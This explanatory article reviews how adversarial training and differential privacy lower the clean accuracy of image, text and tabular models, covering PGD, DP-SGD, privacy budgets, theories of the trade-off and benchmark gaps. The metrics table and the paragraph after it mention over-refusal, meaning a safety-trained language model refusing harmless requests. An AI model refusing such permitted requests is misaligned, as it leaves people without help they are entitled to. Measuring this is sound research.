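# The accuracy cost of adversarial robustness and differential privacy in vision, language and tabular models

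## What are adversarial robustness and differential privacy, and what counts as their cost?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in the training data can change the result of training. A model trained for either property usually does worse at its ordinary task than one trained without it. This happens with images, text and tabular data (rows and columns, such as hospital or bank records).

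Both ideas predate current AI systems. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective method for finding them in neural networks to 2013. DP dates from 2006. It began as a rule for answering questions about databases of personal records without exposing any single row (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023, *How to DP-fy ML*).

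### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In a linear classifier, slight changes can be enough because their effects add up across features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one class if the total score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose there are 100 features, every weight is 1, and an input scores −4. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.1 can raise them all by that amount, which adds 10 to the score. The score goes from −4 to 6, and the predicted class flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 1.

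Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, as a general rule, an attacker can change the score by the permitted change per feature, multiplied by the average size of a weight and the number of features. An image has thousands of features, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. When each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, the error rate of a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

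Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested it and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of a network, and that moving in the attacker's direction crosses more of these regions than moving in a random direction. The linear classifier is therefore best taken as an illustration of how small changes add up.

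The radius, r, is the largest change an attacker may make. The size of a change has two standard measures. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single feature, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every feature by up to r. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the more the attacker changes one feature, the less they can change the others.

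Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of up to eight of those steps, about 3% of the full range, in the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 robust image classifiers with unprotected ones, covers the usual test conditions:

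- ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes
- ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes
- ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes

The two kinds of limit allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rules that out, but it allows shifting every value by slightly more than 2/255, or a single value by half its full range.

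### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for parameters that make the loss, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are, low on average. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that most later work has used:

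min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, v for the alteration, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The attacker chooses v to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximized loss (the outer minimum).

Finding the exact inner maximum is out of reach for a deep network of useful size, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on a batch of images goes like this:

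1. Add a small random alteration to each image, within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a fixed small distance in the direction that increases the loss, then pull back any value that has strayed more than r from the original. The pulling back is the "projection".
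4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the model's parameters as in ordinary training, using the altered images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven repeats, each moving a value by 2/255, with a radius of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and reported that such a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The repeats are needed, because when Mądry and colleagues replaced them with one large step at the same radius, the network overfitted to the narrow set of altered images this produced. It did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD.

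Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within the radius. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Each figure is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find alterations that these missed. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Most image researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which at least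 makes their figures comparable. From a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original label, so even a perfect classifier might not reach 100% on this test.

### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. If the set contains only records of patients with a rare disease, correctly inferring that a person's record was in it reveals that person's diagnosis.

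DP limits such attacks by comparing two imaginary training runs, on datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used for neural networks, a randomised training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

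The output here is the trained model, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

Ignoring δ, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most about 2,981 times as likely at ε = 8. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. After studying the model, they can justifiably be at most 73% sure that it was at ε = 1, but up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1, while at ε = 8 the limit is nearly all of them.

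Values around ε = 8 are normal, although by that reasoning they look close to worthless. Ponomareva and colleagues report that ε is usually below 1 for simple database statistics and up to 10 for deep learning. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) defends the larger values by arguing that the definition covers the worst case, which may be far from what an attacker can do in practice. One example is randomised response, a 1965 survey method in which respondents use coin flips to decide whether to answer truthfully. With two possible answers, a 75% chance of giving the true one corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1, which people have found acceptable. With 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji, the same 75% chance corresponds to ε ≈ 9.3.

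The example shows that the same ε can go with quite different risks. But it is less reassuring than Cyffers suggests, because an observer who moves from a one-in-3,790 guess to 75% confidence has learned a great deal. Auditing, in which researchers attack a trained model and measure how much information leaks, provides better evidence. NIST recommends auditing alongside the theoretical analysis, although a stronger attack might succeed where one has failed.

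The δ term allows for a small probability that the plain ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. This threshold makes sense because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ at about that level. Ponomareva and colleagues add that the Gaussian noise common in practice does not fail this catastrophically, because a somewhat looser limit still holds when the ε limit fails.

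A guarantee also needs a privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record. The unit may be an image, a stretch of text or everything one person contributed. If the unit is the image and someone has a hundred photographs in the dataset, the stated ε applies to each photograph separately, and the guarantee for the person is weaker.

Goodfellow and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues write ε for the radius, while privacy researchers write ε for the privacy budget. A larger radius means a harder test of robustness, but a larger budget means a weaker privacy guarantee. From here on, r is the radius and ε is used only for the privacy budget. Robustness papers also often use δ for the alteration, written v above, but here δ appears only in privacy budgets. Some papers give the radius on the 0–255 scale, so their "8" is the same limit as 8/255.

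### One step of DP-SGD

A developer could train a model normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because there is in general no tight bound on how far one record can shift those parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, instead adds noise throughout training. It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure of computing a gradient on a batch of examples and moving the parameters a little way against it. One step runs as follows:

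1. Draw a random batch, picking each of the N training examples independently with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each example separately. If g is longer than the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
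5. Divide by B and move the parameters against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line:

θ ← θ − (η/B) × [ Σ g / max(1, ‖g‖/C) + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC ]

With a clipping norm of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 4, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 doesn't change. Each example can then shift the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 in every coordinate masks that shift. Clipping and noise both make the gradient less useful for learning, which lowers accuracy. How much accuracy drops depends partly on tuning. DP-SGD is highly sensitive to settings including the clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

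Each step uses the private data again, so privacy losses add up. The simplest way to bound the total is basic composition, which sums the ε values of all the steps and, separately, their δ values (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*). Over thousands of steps, this greatly overstates the loss, so developers instead use a privacy accountant, a calculation that gives a tighter bound.

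The choice of accountant can affect the reported ε as much as the noise does. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for 10,000 training steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. Mokhtari and colleagues ask authors to name their accountant, because a tighter one can make training appear to have improved when it hasn't changed.

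The privacy accounting stops when training ends because DP has a property called post-processing, which means that no computation on a private output can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The developer can publish the model's weights or answer any number of queries with it without adding to the privacy budget, but another round of training on the same records would add to it. *Adversary Instantiation*, a 2021 paper on DP-SGD, points out that the same property justifies step 5, because the gradient is already private when it updates the parameters.

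### What each protection leaves open

Adversarial training protects a model's decisions against someone who alters its inputs once it is in use, while DP protects the training records against someone who studies the finished model. Both are applied during training, but adversarial training changes the inputs and DP-SGD changes the gradients. Neither guarantee implies the other, so a robust classifier may still reveal who was in its training set, and a private one may still misclassify an image after a shift of 8/255.

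DP also does not protect against every privacy attack. According to NIST, it offers no guarantee against model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs the model through queries. Several studies have found it ineffective against attempts to infer properties of whole groups in the training data.

"Robustness" can also refer to a separate property, resistance to poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data before or during training. NIST's examples include campaigns that sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Adversarial training as described above does not aim to prevent poisoning. DP is somewhat relevant because it limits the influence of each record. For the related case of tampered model updates, NIST judges that DP may help somewhat but usually lowers accuracy and does not fully stop the attack.

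### Measuring the cost

The basic measure of cost is the accuracy gap, which is the protected model's score minus that of a stated unprotected reference model, in percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap is 87.3 − 95.2 = −7.9 points. Bunzel defines the gap the same way and treats the benefit, robust accuracy, separately.

The measured accuracy loss can vary a good deal with the choice of reference model. The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 17.9 points below the best unprotected model and 8.5 points below unprotected models of the same architecture. The larger figure is the accuracy lost by choosing a robust model over the best one available, while the smaller is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself. For differential privacy, Cyffers compares 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 with roughly 90% for the best non-private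 models. That gap of about 51 points includes more than the effect of privacy, because the reference is the best model of any design.

Accuracy is the usual measure for classifiers. Work on text and tables needs others:

| Measure | Definition | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test inputs classified correctly | Higher is better |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
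| Log loss | Average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer | 0 is perfect; a 50:50 guess gives 0.69 |
| Perplexity | e raised to the average log loss per token (a word or piece of a word) | 1 is perfect; 20 matches an even guess among 20 tokens |
| Benchmark score | Usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a language model gets right | Higher is better; guessing gives 25% on four-option questions |
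| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that a language model refuses | Lower is better |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is useful when one outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy has 99% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Measuring over-refusal can reveal problems that benchmark scores miss. A language model trained to refuse malicious requests may also refuse harmless ones, while still answering exam questions as well as before. A one-point loss on one of these scales isn't equivalent to a one-point loss on another, so losses must be converted in some way before they can be compared across tasks.

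## Why would resisting altered inputs lower accuracy on ordinary ones?

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points. The reason isn't obvious, because adversarial training uses altered images with correct labels, and developers routinely improve accuracy by training on flipped and cropped copies of photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training did raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones.

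Researchers disagree about whether this loss would remain with unlimited data and ideal training.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that it can remain, and prove it for a simple artificial task:

- The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability.
- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

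Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 around its mean of 0.03y, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so a classifier does better by using the weak ones.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is its mean in the other class. The average of the weak features then predicts the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, about five points below the best clean accuracy.

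No classifier can avoid this conflict by combining the features differently. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p) whenever the radius r is at least 2η. Here δ is an error rate, unrelated to the δ in a privacy budget.

The proof needs two quantities. Say that the weak features point to the class whose distribution they follow. Let A be how often the classifier picks the opposite class when the strong and weak features point to the same one. Let B be how often it sides with the strong feature when they point to different classes. (Both are averages over the two classes.)

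On ordinary inputs, the weak features always point to the correct class. The strong feature agrees with probability p, and the classifier then errs at rate A. Otherwise the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs at rate B. So

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability p the strong feature is right, and the classifier is correct at rate B. Otherwise both are wrong, and it is correct at rate A. Since p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p), which gives

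robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [pA + (1 − p)B] ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit.

Intuitively, the 19% comes from how often the classifier must overrule the strong feature. To reach 99% accuracy, it must do so in at least 80% of the cases where that feature is wrong. The attack creates the same kind of disagreement when the strong feature is right, and the classifier can't tell the two situations apart. It therefore gets at most 20% of those cases right, and 20% of 95% is 19%.

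More data doesn't remove this limit, because it applies even to the best possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave weight only to pixels strongly correlated with the label. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most correlated pixels and then added less correlated ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. This evidence is only suggestive for deep networks that classify photographs, which are far more complex than a linear classifier of two digits.

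### Errors near the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the surface where a model's prediction changes from one class to another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use it to split robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can produce a mistake:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within r of the boundary. This equation holds for every classifier, and both terms could be zero with suitable data, so it can't by itself prove that robustness lowers accuracy.

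Zhang and colleagues give an example where the data do not allow a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width r. A perfect classifier has 0% ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within r of the edge of a stripe, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to r can flip every prediction. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% ordinary error, and its robust error is also 50% because no alteration changes its answer.

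Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(f(x), f(x + v)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, and the other symbols are as before. The first term compares the output on the ordinary input with the correct label. The second compares the outputs on the ordinary and altered inputs, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The developer sets the weight β. In the stripes example, a very small β leads to the perfect classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier.

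On CIFAR-10, with a radius of about 8/255, raising β moved a mid-sized network along the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The tradeoff worsens as the value increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18, but going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

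### The argument that accurate, robust classifiers exist

If photographs were like the stripes, images from different classes would lie very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked four datasets by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

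| Dataset | Usual radius r | Twice the radius | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are more than twice the radius r. If every possible input is this far from any input of another class, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An ordinary input is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2r from any other. After a change of at most r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays the same.

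Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are not separated. The same input can come from either class, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer limit.

But this proves only that a suitable classifier exists, not how to learn it. The nearest-class rule needs the distance to every cat picture that could occur, and a developer has only a sample. Applied to that sample, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which has no such guarantee. The measurements are also weaker evidence than they look. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one of their thousands of colour values, whatever they show, so randomly assigned labels would mostly pass the same test.

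Classes may also overlap in ways that a finite sample doesn't reveal. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this overlap limits provable robustness, because a classifier must correctly classify every input within the radius.

Much of the robustness that Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network learned from its training images did not carry over to new ones. The network correctly classified about 93% of altered training images but only 44% of altered test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. With dropout, the highest clean accuracy of a robust network on SVHN was 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, robust networks still trailed ordinary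 training by more than seven points.

### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a robust classifier needs in another artificial task. The task has two classes and d features. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and the entries of θ are around 1 in size. Random noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4) hides most of the difference between the classes in any one feature.

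One labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are very noisy, but their errors are unrelated to the noise in a new input, so the effects mostly cancel across the features. An attacker can make them add up instead by moving every feature against its weight.

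Averaging the weights over n examples reduces their noise by a factor of √n, so about r²√d examples are enough to resist an attack of radius r, up to a constant factor and if r is not too large. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about r²√d/log d examples. At a fixed radius, a task with 10,000 features needs roughly ten times as many examples for robustness as one with 100, while a single example gives good clean accuracy in both.

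The effect depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is +1 or −1, so rounding altered features back to the nearer value removes the attack, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on them than on photographs.

These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not directly why clean accuracy falls. An example in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) links the two. Every feature but one is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table maps these features to the label. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. A linear classifier can use that sign to classify every ordinary input correctly. But an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the table one row at a time.

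With 27 features, the table has 67 million rows. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, so on average no learning method gets more than 51% robust accuracy. A classifier that ignores the tiny feature also has to guess on unseen rows when the input is unaltered, so its clean accuracy falls to about 50%. The tiny feature is like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, except that here enough data would remove the conflict between robust and clean accuracy.

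Prach and Lampert found signs of this in real images. A network could classify CIFAR-10 images well using only directions in which the images barely vary, and a robust classifier can't use such small differences. More training data consistently improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect, robust predictor exists and every added example has the right label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, illustrate this with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their example has three features, and suitable numbers for it are these:

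1. The true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1.
2. Many weights fit this example. The learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 1).
3. Someone adds the input (1, 1, 0), also with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1).

The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its own. If the second feature has a variance of 10 in ordinary data and the first a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The new example determined only the sum of the two weights, and the learner split that sum incorrectly because its method favors small weights. With enough examples to determine all three weights, this increase in error would disappear.

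Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. According to their paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the gap can vanish in theory, because both methods lead to the same predictor given infinite data if the correct answer never changes within the perturbation radius.

More data can also widen the gap, according to an earlier proof cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020). Raghunathan and colleagues describe parallel work by Min and colleagues in which, at a small radius, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. That could reconcile Raghunathan and colleagues' result with the early benefit and later loss that Tsipras and colleagues observed.

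Raghunathan and colleagues study robust self-training, a remedy that uses unlabelled data. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones. The developer then trains a second model on both sets to be accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to altered ones. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases ordinary error and makes robust error equal to ordinary error.

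Labels matter less for robustness than for accuracy. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability means that the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, which a developer can check without knowing the correct label. The second term of TRADES doesn't require labels either.

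On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model that also used the unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained models with the same data shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

### What the training objective asks for

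Part of the accuracy loss may come from how researchers define robust error during training. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual objective compares the model's output on an altered input with the correct answer for the original input. This makes sense for the label, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But classifiers output probabilities, and the correct probabilities can change within the radius of allowed alterations.

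Suppose 90% of people would call a blurry image a cat, and 60% would say the same of a slightly different version. A perfect model would output 90% for the first and 60% for the second. The usual robustness objective penalises this difference, so it scores a model whose probabilities vary too little above the perfect one.

Pang and colleagues propose comparing the model's output on each altered input with the true probabilities for that input, so that the perfect model again has the lowest error. Developers don't know those probabilities, but the new error differs from a version of the usual one by at most a fixed amount, which reflects how much the true probabilities vary within the radius. This led them to replace the usual loss with the squared difference between probabilities.

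For a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, the change raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%. A gain of two points with no loss of robustness suggests that the old objective lowered clean accuracy more than robustness required. But the gain is small compared with the whole gap, and Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off from limited data remains. Their argument also assumes that the most likely label stays the same within the radius, so it doesn't apply to cases like the stripes.

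### Separating the causes

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 supports different explanations in different settings. For photographs, the evidence suggests that the accuracy loss comes more from limited data and imperfect training than from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy, though some conflict probably remains at the usual perturbation radii.

**Conflict in the data distribution** would persist even with unlimited data and ideal training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify an input using labelled examples supplied alongside it. It proves that, except in special cases, adversarial training leaves them with extra error on clean inputs even when data are unlimited. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple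 model in which some "hard" examples have a useful signal smaller than the attack radius. Training on more of these examples raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy.

Both results rely on artificial distributions, and photographs may not share their structure. The best reason to expect some conflict between robustness and accuracy in CIFAR-10 is evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues that some images altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original label. A classifier can't both recognise what such an image now shows and keep the original label.

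If **too little data** causes the loss, more examples could remove it. The lookup-table example and the gains from unlabelled images both support this explanation. So does a theorem in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It shows that, on the task Schmidt and colleagues studied, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning.

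**Limits of models and training** are separate problems. The main difficulty is probably not that models are too simple to represent a robust classifier, since large networks can classify most altered training images correctly. Prach and Lampert found that even networks restricted by design to guarantee robustness can do this.

Training methods are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation radius. Weakening the alterations to these images during training left the network's robustness almost unchanged and, at a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore loses some clean accuracy by strongly altering images near the decision boundary, with almost no gain in robustness.

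## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers lose?

On the standard image tests, the clean accuracy of robust classifiers averages 4 to 14 percentage points lower than that of unprotected networks with the same architecture, and 8 to 29 points lower than that of the best unprotected models of any architecture.

Both ranges come from Bunzel, who took 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists each model's clean accuracy but not the accuracy an unprotected model would reach, so Bunzel took those figures from other sources.

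### Gaps against different reference models

Bunzel compared each robust model with several references:

- the best, the median and the top-ten median entries on public leaderboards of ordinary accuracy
- the best model available in the year the robust model came out
- an unprotected network of the same or a similar architecture

The table shows the average accuracy gaps to the best model and to networks with exactly the same architecture. Such networks exist for 90 of the 186 models.

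| Test | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best unprotected model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 (30 models) |

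About half of the larger gap on CIFAR-100 is unrelated to adversarial training. Even with ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10, the architecture usually used for matched comparisons on this dataset, scores 80.8%, 15 points below the best leaderboard entry.

Training data also affects the comparison. The best ImageNet reference, at 91.0%, is CoCa, an image–text model trained on far more than ImageNet, while nearly all the robust ImageNet models were trained on ImageNet alone. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data from a second set of references, but the filter relied on the leaderboard's own labels and left CoCa in.

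The median leaderboard entry on ImageNet has a gap of 9.5 points, close to the figure for matched architectures. The match is partly luck, since the leaderboard includes entries as low as 38.1% from models that learned from only a few examples per class. Comparing each robust model with the best model from its own year changes little, because ordinary accuracy on CIFAR had already peaked by 2020.

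The loss varies widely around these averages. Among exact matches, robust classifiers lose between 2.2 and 15.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, while on ImageNet the change ranges from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 20.5.

The gap is smallest under the ℓ2 limit, the weaker of the two CIFAR-10 attacks. Adversarial training with a small enough radius can even raise clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) tested a radius of 0.5/255 on ImageNet, an eighth of the usual one, and clean accuracy rose for transformers but fell for convolutional networks.

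### How far to trust these gaps

Bunzel used a related network as a proxy for 94 models whose architectures had no published unprotected score. This seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.1%, which Bunzel lists as 20.2 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy scores 95.3%, which is its score on CIFAR-10. The average CIFAR-100 gap is 17.5 points with proxies included and 14.0 points with exact matches only. The 14.0-point figure is safer, even though it is based on only ten models.

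Bunzel also took the reference scores from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose scores from the original training recipes over those from improved ones, which makes the gaps look smaller. A better test trains both the ordinary and robust versions of a network in the same project. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of one transformer. The ordinary versions reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% on ImageNet, and adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about 10%, roughly in line with Bunzel's 8.5 points.

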